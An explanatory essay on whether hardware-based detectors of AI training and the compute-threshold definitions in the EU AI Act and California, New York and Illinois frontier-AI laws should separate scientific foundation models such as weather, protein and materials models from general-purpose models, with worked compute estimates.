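# Scientific foundation models and the detection of AI training: should hardware rules tell them apart from general-purpose models?

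## Why a detector is right to flag scientific model training

A scientific foundation model is a large neural network that researchers train on data from one scientific field, such as atmospheric states, protein sequences or atomic structures, and then adapt to many tasks in that field. They train it on graphics processors (GPUs) and similar chips for neural-network arithmetic, together called accelerators, which AI companies also use to train general-purpose models. A general-purpose model can do a wide range of unrelated tasks competently, and in practice it nearly always generates language.

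Several proposals for governing AI depend on those chips. A hardware rule is a legal or treaty rule for which inspectors check compliance using evidence from the chips or the data centre. The proposals mostly concern frontier training of general-purpose models, meaning training at or near the largest scale of its time. An inspector would look for such training with a detector, which is a classifier that uses physical or hardware signals to label a workload as training, inference (running a finished model) or non-AI computing. Many detectors use telemetry, the readings of power, memory use and network traffic that a chip or cluster routinely produces.

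When meteorologists train a weather model on a cluster, a good detector will correctly report "training". Whether the rule behind the detector was meant to cover weather models is a separate question, and improving the detector can't settle it.

### The training step

A neural network is a long chain of multiplications and additions whose results depend on adjustable numbers, the weights. Training is a search for good values of those numbers, and it repeats one step over and over:

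1. In the forward pass, the network turns a batch of examples into predictions, and a loss function scores how wrong they are.
2. In the backward pass, the computation runs from the output back to the input and yields a gradient for every weight: how much the loss would change if that weight moved slightly.
3. In the weight update, an optimiser moves every weight a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss.

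In its simplest form, the update is θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where θ stands for the weights, L for the loss and η for the step size. Training repeats this update many times. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes protein models trained for 150,000 updates, with about 2 million tokens in each. A token is the unit that a sequence model reads, which is a single amino acid here and a word or part of a word in a text model. Inference normally needs only the forward pass.

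People count all this arithmetic in FLOP. One FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication, and training compute is the total FLOP spent on training a model. The backward pass costs roughly twice as much as the forward pass. For a standard transformer, the architecture behind nearly all language models, the forward pass takes about 2 FLOP per weight per token and the backward pass about 4, which gives the usual approximation

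C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is training compute, N the number of weights and D the number of tokens. An invented model with 1 billion weights and 100 billion tokens would need about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Some papers use the petaFLOP-day instead, which is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. A chip's speed in FLOP per second is a different quantity, and it gives training compute only after someone multiplies it by the length of the run.

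The three operations and the unit do not depend on the subject of the data, so a FLOP used to process air pressure data counts the same as a FLOP used to process English prose.

### The same step on proteins, weather and atoms

For a language model, an example is a stretch of text, the prediction is a probability for each possible next token, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token.

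A protein language model is trained on amino acid sequences instead of text. Typically it predicts amino acids that have been hidden from a sequence, and the loss is again a sum of negative log-probabilities. ESM-2, from Facebook AI, is the best-known example. Biologists use the internal representations of such models to predict a protein's structure, its stability or the effect of a mutation, and they use generative versions to propose new proteins. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks training compute, classifies these models separately from specialised ones such as AlphaFold, which predict particular properties like structure.

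The clearest evidence that the training step carries over from language models to scientific models comes from xTrimoPGLM, a protein language model with 100 billion weights that analyses existing proteins and generates new ones. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2024) took their training framework from GLM-130B, a language model. They ran the forward and backward passes in 16-bit arithmetic, updated the weights with AdamW (an optimiser that language-model developers also use), and split the work across GPUs with the same kinds of parallelism. The paper gives the settings specific to the protein model and refers readers to the GLM-130B paper for the rest. They also estimated training compute with 6ND, a formula from research on language models.

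Weather models look less like language models from the outside. FourCastNet (Pathak, Subramanian and colleagues, 2022) takes in 20 variables, including wind, temperature and humidity, on a global grid of 720 by 1,440 points, and predicts the same variables six hours later. To forecast a week, the user feeds each prediction back in as the next input. Pathak and colleagues trained the model on ERA5, a reanalysis dataset, which reconstructs past weather on a grid from observations and a numerical model. They proposed using it for wind-energy planning, storm tracking and very large ensembles of forecasts, since a week-long forecast takes under two seconds.

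GraphCast, from Google DeepMind, takes in the current weather state and the one from six hours earlier, and predicts the state six hours ahead as 227 values at each of about a million grid points. Forecasters can use its output to predict tropical cyclone tracks, atmospheric rivers and extreme temperatures. It is a graph neural network, which passes messages between neighbouring points on a mesh, rather than a transformer. Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2022), in *GraphCast*, still trained it by gradient descent and backpropagation, using AdamW to minimise a weighted squared error against ERA5. As training went on, they had the model forecast up to twelve steps in a row before each update and sent the gradients back through the whole chain, which made each training step longer but kept the same three parts. Training took about four weeks on 32 of Google's TPU chips, while a ten-day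 forecast takes under a minute on one.

Recent work has moved weather models closer to language-model practice. Subramanian, Nigmetov and colleagues (2026), in *On Neural Scaling Laws for Weather Emulation through Continual Training*, deliberately dropped most of the domain-specific design and trained a plain transformer on the problem

uₙ₊₁ = F(uₙ)

where uₙ is the state of the atmosphere at one time step and F is the network. The loss is the mean squared error. They set their budgets in FLOP and followed language-model research in how they varied model size, data and learning rate. Hatanpää, Ku and colleagues (2025), in *AERIS*, built transformers of up to 80 billion weights that produce many alternative forecasts by gradually removing noise, an approach that GenCast, Google DeepMind's successor to GraphCast, had already applied with a graph network. The FourCastNet line has continued too: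 *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) list a 2025 paper alongside the original ones.

Protein models have followed a similar course. ESMC learned from 6.2 trillion tokens, up from 1 trillion for its predecessor, ESM-2, according to *Task- and dataset-specific information in protein language models* (2026). *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) covers several other new families, including ESM3, which models sequence, structure and function together, and ProGen3, which predicts the next amino acid much as a chatbot's model predicts the next word. In September 2026, *ProtLingo* (2026) introduced a model that starts from ESM-2's finished weights. A month later, *Trion-1* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) described a model that handles ordinary language as well as protein sequence and structure. Models like this start to blur the boundary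 between "scientific" and "language" training.

In materials science, the equivalent is the interatomic potential. Meta's UMA takes in the positions and chemical elements of a set of atoms, with electric charge and spin where they matter, and predicts the energy of the arrangement and the force on each atom. Chemists otherwise calculate these values with density functional theory, a quantum-mechanical method that can take hours, while the network takes less than a second. They use the forces to simulate how molecules and materials move, with applications in drug discovery, energy storage and semiconductors. *UMA* (Wood, Dzamba and colleagues, 2025) reports training the family of models on about half a billion atomic structures. Meta released an updated small model, UMA-S-1.2, in March 2026, and *Radial Kernel Attention for Global Feature Exchange* (2026) already compares its model with a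 further revision, UMA-S-1.2.1.

### Wrong labels and out-of-scope flags

So a detector that reports "training" on any of these runs is correct. Two kinds of problems can still follow, and they have different remedies.

A detector makes a mistake when it mislabels a workload. For example, it might report training when a weather centre is running a conventional simulation on its GPUs. Such a simulation solves the equations of fluid motion and has no weights to train. The detector would also be mistaken if it missed a training run.

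An out-of-scope flag is a correct detection of training that the rule is not meant to regulate. In *FourCastNet*, a second paper on the weather model, Kurth, Subramanian and colleagues (2022) trained the model on 3,072 GPUs in 67.4 minutes. A detector on that machine should report training across thousands of chips. That report would be true but irrelevant to a rule for frontier general-purpose models.

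A detector would probably mislabel some scientific workloads as well. The versions of UMA that conserve energy compute forces by differentiating the energy, which takes a backward pass even during inference, when no weights change. A simulation that calls such a model thousands or millions of times could therefore look like training. This is a guess based on how the model works, and someone would have to measure it. But engineers know how to work on this kind of mistake, by collecting labelled examples of the confusing workload, retraining the detector, and looking for a signal that separates the two cases.

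No such fix exists for the out-of-scope flag, because the detector made no error. Raising the detector's threshold doesn't help much either. It reduces wrong labels but causes the detector to miss more training, and there is no reason to expect it to remove flags on weather models rather than language models. Telling the two apart requires other information about the run; otherwise, the rule has to change.

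### A thousand jobs

An invented example shows how much of the problem a better detector can remove. Suppose a data centre runs 1,000 jobs, of which 100 are training and 2 of those are in scope of the rule. The other 98 training jobs might be for weather models, protein models, student projects and small commercial models.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) reports error rates for a GPU-telemetry classifier on undisguised workloads. The classifier caught 98.90% of training (its recall) and wrongly flagged 3.06% of everything else as training (its false-positive rate). At those rates, it would flag 0.989 × 100 = 98.9 of the 100 training jobs and 0.0306 × 900 = 27.5 of the 900 other jobs.

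| Expected flags among 1,000 jobs | With the measured error rates | With a perfect detector |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels (not training) | 27.5 | 0 |
| Out-of-scope flags | 96.9 | 98 |
| In-scope training | 2.0 | 2 |
| All flags | 126.4 | 100 |
| Share of flags in scope | 1.6% | 2% |

Perfecting the detector would save an inspector real work by reducing the number of flags per in-scope run from about 64 to 50, but 98 of 100 flags would still be on runs that the rule doesn't cover. In general, if a detector catches in-scope and out-of-scope training equally well, the share of its flags that are in scope cannot exceed the share of training that is in scope. That limit is 2% here and might well be zero at a national weather centre.

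The example applies Rahman and Tajdari's error rates to whole jobs, but they measured those rates on 30-second windows of telemetry. A monitor that pooled many windows from one job could have quite different error rates. The argument relies on the right-hand column, though, which doesn't depend on those rates.

Published accuracy figures do not show this problem because they count out-of-scope flags as successes. Rahman and Tajdari designed their classifier around the question "Is a monitored GPU being used for training?", and their examples of training include a small image classifier and the fine-tuning of BERT, an early language model. Flagging either one raises the score. Their 1,404 runs totaled about 117 GPU-hours, so a rule about frontier training would cover none of them. Their precision, the share of flags that really were training, was 97.39%. That figure also depends on the mix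 of runs, 867 of which were training. With the invented mix above, the same error rates give a precision of about 78%, which still counts every flagged weather model as correct.

Anyone who writes a hardware rule, or has to judge a flagged run under one, therefore needs answers that the word "training" does not supply:

- Which training is the rule aimed at, and does its text already leave scientific models out?
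- How large is the flagged run in FLOP, and how close does that bring it to the rule's threshold?
- Can power, memory and network signals show that a run is scientific, beyond showing that it is training?
- If they can't, what other evidence would establish what is being trained, and could an operator fake it?
- Are some scientific runs, biological ones above all, a concern in their own right?
- Given all that, should the rule separate science from general-purpose training, and by what test?

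## Which training the rules aim at

The AI laws that the European Union and three American states have adopted rely on developers to determine whether their models are covered, and then to notify a regulator or publish documents. These are not hardware rules, but someone drafting a hardware rule will probably borrow a definition from them, since companies already know the wording. Most of the definitions combine an amount of training compute, which an inspector might be able to estimate from chips, with a description of how general the model is, which is much harder to establish from outside.

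### The European Commission's criterion

Under the EU's AI Act, companies that place a general-purpose model on the European market must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Article 3(63) of the Act defines such a model by its "significant generality" and its ability to do a wide range of distinct tasks competently, but gives developers no way to measure either. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), dated 18 July 2025, offer a simpler test. As an "indicative criterion", the Commission treats a model as general-purpose if it meets both of these conditions:

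- its training compute is greater than 10²³ FLOP
- it can generate language (as text or audio), images from text, or video from text

The Commission chose 10²³ FLOP because developers typically use about that much to train a model with a billion weights on a large amount of data, roughly 17 trillion tokens by the 6ND approximation. *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, by the law firm Bird & Bird, notes that the Commission had first proposed 10²². Several of the reference models behind the lower figure came from academic groups and research non-profits that had trained them only for research, and the Commission later judged these models unrepresentative of what the Act should cover. So the Commission had already set the number partly to keep small research models out of scope, whatever the subject of their data.

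The European Commission justifies the condition on output by saying that models that generate language can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and that no other kind of output gives a model such a wide range of abilities. It acknowledges that image and video generators usually have a narrower range, but includes them because they can produce varied visual content.

In exceptional cases, whether a model is general-purpose depends on its real generality, regardless of whether it meets the criterion.

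Nine of the worked examples in the guidelines involve the same training compute, 10²⁴ FLOP, but only one, a model that learned from a broad range of natural language, is in scope. The others transcribe speech, generate speech from text, sharpen images, repair images, play chess or video games, model weather or physical systems, write music, or produce sound effects. An inspector could not distinguish the in-scope model from the other eight by training compute alone, even with perfect measurements.

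The European Commission's most relevant example is a hypothetical model trained specifically on weather patterns or physical systems, with ten times the threshold amount of compute. If the model can't generate text, speech, images from text or video from text, the criterion puts it out of scope, and if it can only do a narrow set of tasks, that confirms the result. Its developer would be in a much stronger position with a regulator than the developer of a speech transcriber, who has to rely on the override because the transcriber produces text and so meets the criterion.

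The condition on output excludes some large scientific models that the Act might otherwise treat as general. Recital 98, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles, suggests that a model should count as general if it has at least a billion weights and learned from a large amount of data through self-supervision. (In self-supervision the training targets come from the data itself, such as a word hidden from a sentence.) The protein model xTrimoPGLM, with 100 billion weights, would seem to qualify, and perhaps the AERIS weather models would too, the largest of which has 80 billion. Neither meets the Commission's criterion, because neither produces language or pictures on request.

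The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The European Commission says in its FAQ that the criterion is "not an absolute rule" and that it will look at each case, though it will base its enforcement on the guidelines. The 10²³ figure still applied at the end of July 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026). An amending regulation that month, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the duties on high-risk AI systems. But the duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine their providers since 2 August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

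### The higher European threshold and the research exclusions

Under *Article 51* of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model whose cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", which makes it a model with systemic risk. Its provider must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

This presumption applies only to general-purpose models. A pure weather model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, or even 10²⁶, would not trigger it. An inspector who sees a very large run therefore has to determine whether the model is general-purpose before applying the higher threshold.

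A provider whose model crosses the threshold must notify the European Commission within two weeks. Because companies plan their compute in advance, the notice is sometimes due before training ends. The provider may argue that the model is not among the most advanced and so should not carry the label, but it must prove this, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission wants to see achieved or forecast benchmark results. It also strongly advises providers to describe the architecture, the number of weights and training examples, the handling of the data, and the model's inputs and outputs. Almost all of this information has to come from the developer's own files. A laboratory that trained a very large model on both text and scientific data might well have to go through this procedure, and a power reading would do little to support its argument.

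The Commission could change the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, because Article 51 gives it the power to do so. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would soon pass the threshold, that experts and EU governments had urged an update, and that the Commission had not committed to one. A higher threshold would relieve some companies behind the frontier, but it wouldn't change the position of a weather model.

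The Act also exempts research in several ways, none of which depends on compute. Article 2(6), which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, excludes AI models developed and used for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and the definition of a general-purpose model has a similar exception for research and prototyping. Recital 25 of the EU AI Act, *No application to scientific research and development*, explains that legislators wanted to support innovation and respect the freedom of science. It adds that a system within the Act's scope must comply once someone places it on the market.

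These exclusions do not cover all scientific models. The words "sole purpose" probably mean that the research exclusion does not apply to a weather model that an energy company uses to plan its wind farms, or a protein model that a drug company sells access to. Such models still avoid the general-purpose duties, but because they are narrow. A university group that trained a large language model purely to study it could fall under the research exclusion, even though the training run would look like any other language-model run.

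These exclusions are also hard to apply to a flagged run because they depend on how the finished model will be used. During training, the developers may not have decided on a use, and they can later sell a model they built for research.

### California, New York and Illinois

Three American states now use almost the same definition. California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. In the unofficial copy of the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a "foundation model" is an AI model that meets all of these conditions:

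1. its developer trained it on broad data
2. its developer designed it for "generality of output"
3. people can adapt it to many "distinctive tasks"

A "frontier model" is a foundation model whose training took more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. Frontier developers must publish a transparency report for each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk.

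New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act began differently. Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its threshold is also 10²⁶ operations, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a legal summary, lists the same conditions for a foundation model, namely broad data, generality of output and adaptability to a range of tasks.

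Illinois followed with SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026 and which takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Digital Policy Alert, *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). The engrossed bill, an earlier version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, repeats California's three conditions and its 10²⁶ figure with only trivial changes in wording. The signed law still follows those definitions closely, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), and its main addition is a mandatory audit by an independent third party.

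Meteorologists call a network a foundation model when other people can adapt it to many tasks within meteorology. The state definitions require more than that. It's difficult to argue that anyone designed FourCastNet for generality of output, because all its uses, such as storm tracking and wind-energy planning, start from a predicted state of the atmosphere, even if a lawyer could call them distinctive tasks. The data condition is less clear. A reanalysis dataset covers the whole globe over decades but describes only weather, and SB 53 doesn't define "broad." Since a model must meet all the conditions, the one on output is probably enough to exclude weather, protein and materials models.

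The legislators' stated concerns mostly support the same conclusion. In the opening findings of SB 53, as copied in AGORA, California's legislators list medicine, wildfire forecasting and climate science among the benefits they hope AI will bring. The catastrophic risks they define involve models that give expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carry out serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or evade their developers' control. A weather model has no obvious way to do any of these things, though a biological model might be able to help with weapons.

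State rules treat academic researchers unevenly. New York conditionally exempts accredited colleges and universities that do academic research, the National Law Review reports. The exemption may also cover Empire AI, a consortium of New York research institutions that share computing power, which the bill tracker BillTrack50 mentions together with academic research. Neither SB 53's definitions nor those in the Illinois General Assembly's engrossed bill exempt universities. In the Illinois bill, a "person" can be any nongovernmental organisation, so a private university that trained a frontier model would seem to count as a developer, while a national weather service would not. The revenue test doesn't reliably protect universities either, because some of them take in more than $500 million a year and the definition isn't limited to companies.

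For now these questions are mostly theoretical, because whether a scientific model's training data is broad matters only if the training run exceeds 10²⁶ operations. Only a handful of models exceed that threshold, though analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

Federal law may take the same approach. The U.S. House of Representatives' draft bill *The Frontier Act* (July 2026) also starts its definition of a foundation model with training on a broad data set. Meanwhile, a federal executive order has set up a voluntary regime for "frontier models" without giving a compute figure, which Crowell & Moring note is left to the director of the National Security Agency.

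### Models that learn from text and from science

These definitions are easiest to apply when a model is clearly about language or clearly about something else. They are harder to apply to models that mix the two, and some small design choices can change whether a model meets them.

xTrimoPGLM learned from protein sequences, which it writes as strings of letters. A pure protein model like this probably fails the European Commission's text criterion, even though the Commission understands "text" to include computer code. The Commission singled out language because models use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and a string of amino acids doesn't let a model discuss history or plan a trip. This is an inference from the Commission's reasoning, since none of its examples concerns proteins. The output condition in the state laws gives the same result.

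Trion-1, which handles ordinary language as well as proteins, is closer to being a general-purpose model. If it can write ordinary text, it meets the European condition on output, and its classification then depends on its training compute. Below 10²³ FLOP, it would be general-purpose only in the exceptional case that it still showed real generality. Above that figure, its developers would have to show that it does only a narrow set of tasks competently. That might be easy if it can write only about proteins, but quite hard if it also drafts emails and writes software. In the American states, Trion-1 could be a foundation model if its text was broad enough, but it would be a frontier model only above 10²⁶ operations.

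The European criterion combines total training compute with the ability to generate language, and it sets no minimum share for the language part. Suppose a weather service trains a network with 5 × 10²³ FLOP, nearly all of it on reanalysis data, and adds a small component that writes forecast bulletins. That component appears to bring the whole model within the criterion, so the weather service would have to rely on the override, as the speech transcriber's developer does. Without the bulletins, the service could rely on the Commission's weather example alone. The chips would do almost the same computation in both training runs.

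Many scientific teams will take a finished language model and continue training it on their own data. In Europe, someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than one-third of the original training compute, according to the European Commission's FAQ. Suppose a materials laboratory starts from a language model trained with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and trains it further on crystal structures. The laboratory would become a provider if it used more than 10²⁴ FLOP. A run of 2 × 10²³ FLOP would give it no new duties, even though that run alone exceeds the general-purpose threshold.

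SB 53 uses a different rule with a similar effect. It counts the original training toward a modified model's compute, but in the text that AGORA reproduces, a "frontier developer" must itself have used, or intend to use, enough computing power to meet the 10²⁶ figure. A laboratory that made a modest addition to somebody else's frontier model would not qualify. In both systems, an inspector would have to know which weights the training run started from and how much compute went into them, possibly years earlier in another country.

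| Model | European guidelines | The three state laws |
|---|---|---|
| Weather or physical-systems model, 10²⁴ FLOP | Out, by the Commission's own example | Out: below 10²⁶, and narrow output |
| xTrimoPGLM (proteins only) | Probably out: protein sequences are not language in the relevant sense | Probably out: narrow output |
| Trion-1 (language and proteins) | In if above 10²³ FLOP, unless its tasks are narrow | In only above 10²⁶, and if its data and output are general |
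| Invented forecaster with a bulletin writer, 5 × 10²³ FLOP | Meets the criterion; out if its tasks are narrow | Out: below 10²⁶ |
| Invented materials model: 2 × 10²³ FLOP added to a 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP language model | The laboratory does not become a provider | Out: below 10²⁶ |

### Rules that count only computation

A rule-maker can avoid these problems by dropping generality as a criterion and regulating any training run above a certain size. The United States came close to this with Executive Order 14110, in force from October 2023 to January 2025. As Rahman and Tajdari recount, it required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP to the federal government, along with their cybersecurity and risk management practices. The order set a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences. By their account, a weather model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP would have been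 reportable, just as a chatbot would.

Several proposed international agreements, cited by Rahman and Tajdari, would also use compute thresholds to decide which training runs governments audit, register or prohibit. The one that would depend most directly on a detector comes from Scher and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI. It would have governments monitor training above certain compute thresholds and restrict or prohibit it. Inference would remain legal, so inspectors would need to tell training from inference on the chips they monitor.

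Flagging an out-of-scope training run has much more serious consequences under a prohibition. A developer wrongly treated as covered by SB 53 has to publish some documents, while a weather service wrongly treated as covered by a ban might have to stop its training run. A treaty that capped all training at 10²³ FLOP with no exceptions would forbid the 10²⁴ FLOP weather model that the Commission deliberately excludes from its rules, and inspectors who enforced the cap against that model would be applying the treaty correctly.

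Negotiators could exempt narrow models, and would face strong scientific and commercial pressure to do so. But the treaty would then have to describe what makes a model general, which the compute threshold had avoided, and developers would have more reason to lie about their models than they do under the present state laws. Someone who wanted to train a forbidden language model would be tempted to call it a weather model if weather models were exempt. Under the state laws, the same lie would save the developer only some paperwork and an audit. A treaty with an exemption would therefore need better evidence about what a model is than any of the existing laws do.

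### What a chip could show

An inspector can take the definitions apart and compare each piece with what telemetry and other physical signals from the chips reveal.

| Element of the definition | Where it appears | Could physical signals show it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training, as opposed to inference | Treaty proposals; implied in the laws | Usually |
| Compute of a single run | All of them | Roughly, with enough coverage of the chips |
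| Cumulative compute, with later fine-tuning | AI Act, state laws | Only if someone links the separate runs to one model |
| Breadth of the training data | State laws | No |
| Kind of output (language, images, video) | European guidelines | No |
| Range of tasks | AI Act, state laws | No; someone has to test the model |
| Design for generality | State laws | No; this concerns the developer's intentions |
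| Research purpose or academic status | AI Act, New York | No |
| Placing on the market | AI Act | No |
| Annual revenue | State laws | No |

Everything that separates a general-purpose model from a scientific one is in the lower part of the table. Legislators define generality by what goes into a model and what comes out of it, and physical signals reveal neither. Rahman and Tajdari present this as an advantage of their telemetry, which records the physical effects of computation without accessing the weights, the training data or the hyperparameters (the settings that developers choose before training). Companies would be far less willing to accept monitoring that read their data, but the same privacy prevents regulators from using the detector to tell whether a model is general-purpose under the law.

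More precise sensors wouldn't obviously help. Even if an inspector could tell from network traffic that a cluster was training a large transformer, that would reveal very little about the breadth of the data. xTrimoPGLM, for example, took its training framework from a language model. Some weather models use unusual architectures that might leave a recognisable trace, but an inspector could use that trace only as a clue, because the legal definitions don't mention architecture.

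California law requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. Under the text in AGORA, the department must consider whether parties other than the developer can verify that a model is covered, whether the determination could be simpler, and whether developers could make it before training starts. A threshold based only on compute would do well on all three counts, but it would also treat a large weather model and a large language model alike.

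## Working out how large a scientific run is

Most of the rules described above depend at least partly on training compute, so an inspector with a flagged run needs to estimate it. The European Commission's guidelines call the two standard methods hardware-based and architecture-based. A hardware-based estimate starts from the chips and the length of the run, which an inspector can often observe from outside. An architecture-based estimate starts from the model's weights and training data, which the developer usually has to supply. It's worth doing both when possible, because a large disagreement means someone has made a bad assumption or given a false figure.

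### Estimating from chips and hours

The hardware-based formula is

C = number of chips × peak rate × utilisation × time

The peak rate is on the manufacturer's data sheet. Nvidia's A100, which several teams in this section used, can do at most 312 trillion FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic. Utilisation is the share of the peak rate that the run achieves. In practice it is well below 100%, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips.

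The formula works well for the largest model in the weather scaling study by Subramanian and colleagues. They trained it on 64 A100s for about 3.3 days, or 285,000 seconds, at about 40% utilisation:

64 × 3.12 × 10¹⁴ × 0.40 × 285,000 ≈ 2.3 × 10²¹ FLOP

They report 2.25 × 10²¹.

An inspector would probably know the number of chips and the hours, but would be less sure of the other two inputs. The peak rate depends on the number format. According to Hatanpää and colleagues, who built the AERIS weather models on Argonne National Laboratory's Aurora supercomputer, each of Aurora's GPUs can do 458 trillion FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic but only 45 trillion in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, so assuming the wrong format would put the estimate off by a factor of about ten.

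Utilisation varies a lot too, even on one machine. Hatanpää and colleagues measured it for four sizes of AERIS model on Aurora and got between 21.6% and 38.4%. The operation count is also ambiguous, because developers often save memory by discarding intermediate results from the forward pass and recomputing them during the backward pass. This typically adds about a third to the arithmetic. The chips perform these extra operations, but 6ND leaves them out, so a hardware rule should specify whether to include them.

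An inspector who only needs to rule out a very large run can calculate a ceiling by assuming 100% utilisation, without having to guess the real figure. *Modeling Protein Using Large-scale Pretrain Language Model* (2021) describes two protein models, with 1.2 billion and 3 billion weights, that took about three weeks to train on 480 of Nvidia's older V100 GPUs. At a V100's peak of about 125 trillion FLOP per second, the cluster could have done at most 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP in that time for both models together, and the true total must have been well below that. The FourCastNet run mentioned earlier used 3,072 GPUs but lasted only 67.4 minutes, so its ceiling at an A100's peak rate is much lower, at about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP.

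The total compute used on a cluster can also be much larger than the compute used to train any one model. Subramanian and colleagues used roughly 5,000 GPU-hours on their largest model, 4,000 on the smaller models in the study and 2,000 on tuning. An inspector who added these up would get a total more than twice the size of the largest run.

### Estimating from weights and tokens

The architecture-based formula is the 6ND approximation, C ≈ 6 × weights × tokens. xTrimoPGLM, the protein language model with 100 billion weights, is a good case for comparing the two methods, because enough information is public to apply both. Chen and colleagues trained it on 1 trillion tokens, so

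C ≈ 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹² = 6 × 10²³ FLOP

Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* gives the same figure. It also gives the hardware, 768 A100s, and the dates, 18 January to 30 June 2023. That is 163 days, or 14.1 million seconds, in which the cluster could have done

768 × 3.12 × 10¹⁴ × 1.41 × 10⁷ ≈ 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP

at its peak rate. Dividing 6 × 10²³ by this number gives a utilisation of about 18%. An inspector who knew only the chips and the dates, and who assumed the 40% that a well-tuned transformer can reach, would have estimated about 1.35 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is more than twice the true figure.

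The 18% is an average over the whole period, so it includes any days when the cluster was idle or restarting after a failure. The end date is also uncertain, since Epoch AI notes that a preprint from July 2023 described the training as still under way. If the model reached its trillionth token after June, average utilisation was lower than 18%.

The D in 6ND is the number of tokens that the model processes, including repeats. Chen and colleagues collected about 940 million distinct protein sequences, containing roughly 200 billion amino acids, and the model went through them about five times. Using the size of the dataset as D would give 1.2 × 10²³, a fifth of the right answer. This mistake is easy to make with scientific models, because their datasets are often small and developers reuse them heavily.

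### Where 6ND goes wrong

For text, it's fairly clear what a token is. With other kinds of data, the developer decides how to divide the input, and the estimate of the run's size depends on that decision.

Subramanian and colleagues divide the globe into square patches of 4 by 4 grid points, which gives 64,800 patches for each state of the atmosphere. They trained their largest model, with 1.24 billion weights, for 288,000 updates of 16 states each. If each patch counts as a token, the run used about 3 × 10¹¹ tokens, and 6ND gives 2.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, within about 2% of the published number. AERIS treats every grid point as a token, which would require about 16 times as much compute for a model with the same number of weights and the same data.

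6ND also leaves out most of the computation for attention, in which a transformer compares tokens with each other. This computation is small for short texts but grows with the number of comparisons, so an inspector might reasonably add a correction for long inputs. The 1.24-billion-weight model doesn't need one because it is a Swin transformer, which compares patches only within small windows. Each window here holds 162 patches, so attention adds less than 2% to the 6ND figure. If the model compared all 64,800 patches with each other, attention would add about six times the 6ND figure, so a correction that assumed it did would inflate the estimate about sevenfold.

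For GraphCast, a graph network, 6ND is close to useless. The released version that Subramanian and colleagues examined has only 36.4 million weights, and Google DeepMind trained the model on 32 states at a time for 300,000 updates, or 9.6 million states in all. If one state counts as a token, 6ND gives 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. If one grid point counts as a token, it gives 2 × 10²¹. Subramanian and colleagues avoided the question by having the compiler count the operations in one forward pass, which came to 2.97 × 10¹³ FLOP. The rest is multiplication:

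- 9.6 million forward passes take 2.85 × 10²⁰ FLOP.
- Backward passes cost twice as much again, which brings the total to 8.55 × 10²⁰.
- Fine-tuning on forecasts of 2 to 12 steps adds the equivalent of 77,000 single-step updates, or 2.2 × 10²⁰.

The result is about 1.1 × 10²¹ FLOP, which they call a preliminary estimate. GraphCast trained for four weeks on 32 TPU v4 chips, each with a peak rate of 275 trillion FLOP per second. At that rate the chips could have done about 2 × 10²² FLOP, so utilisation was about 5%. Subramanian and colleagues point out that memory speed limits graph operations, so the chips spend most of their time waiting for data. An inspector who assumed 40% utilisation would have overestimated GraphCast's training compute by a factor of eight.

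D is easy to get wrong for diffusion models such as AERIS, because developers can reuse the same weather many times, adding different noise each time. Hatanpää and colleagues trained AERIS on 3 million images, each a state of the atmosphere. Their training data has four states a day from 1979 to 2018, or only about 58,000 distinct states, so each appeared about 50 times. The compute used for a forecast is also a poor guide to training compute, because a trained AERIS model needs ten denoising steps to move the weather forward once, while a training example needs only one forward and one backward pass.

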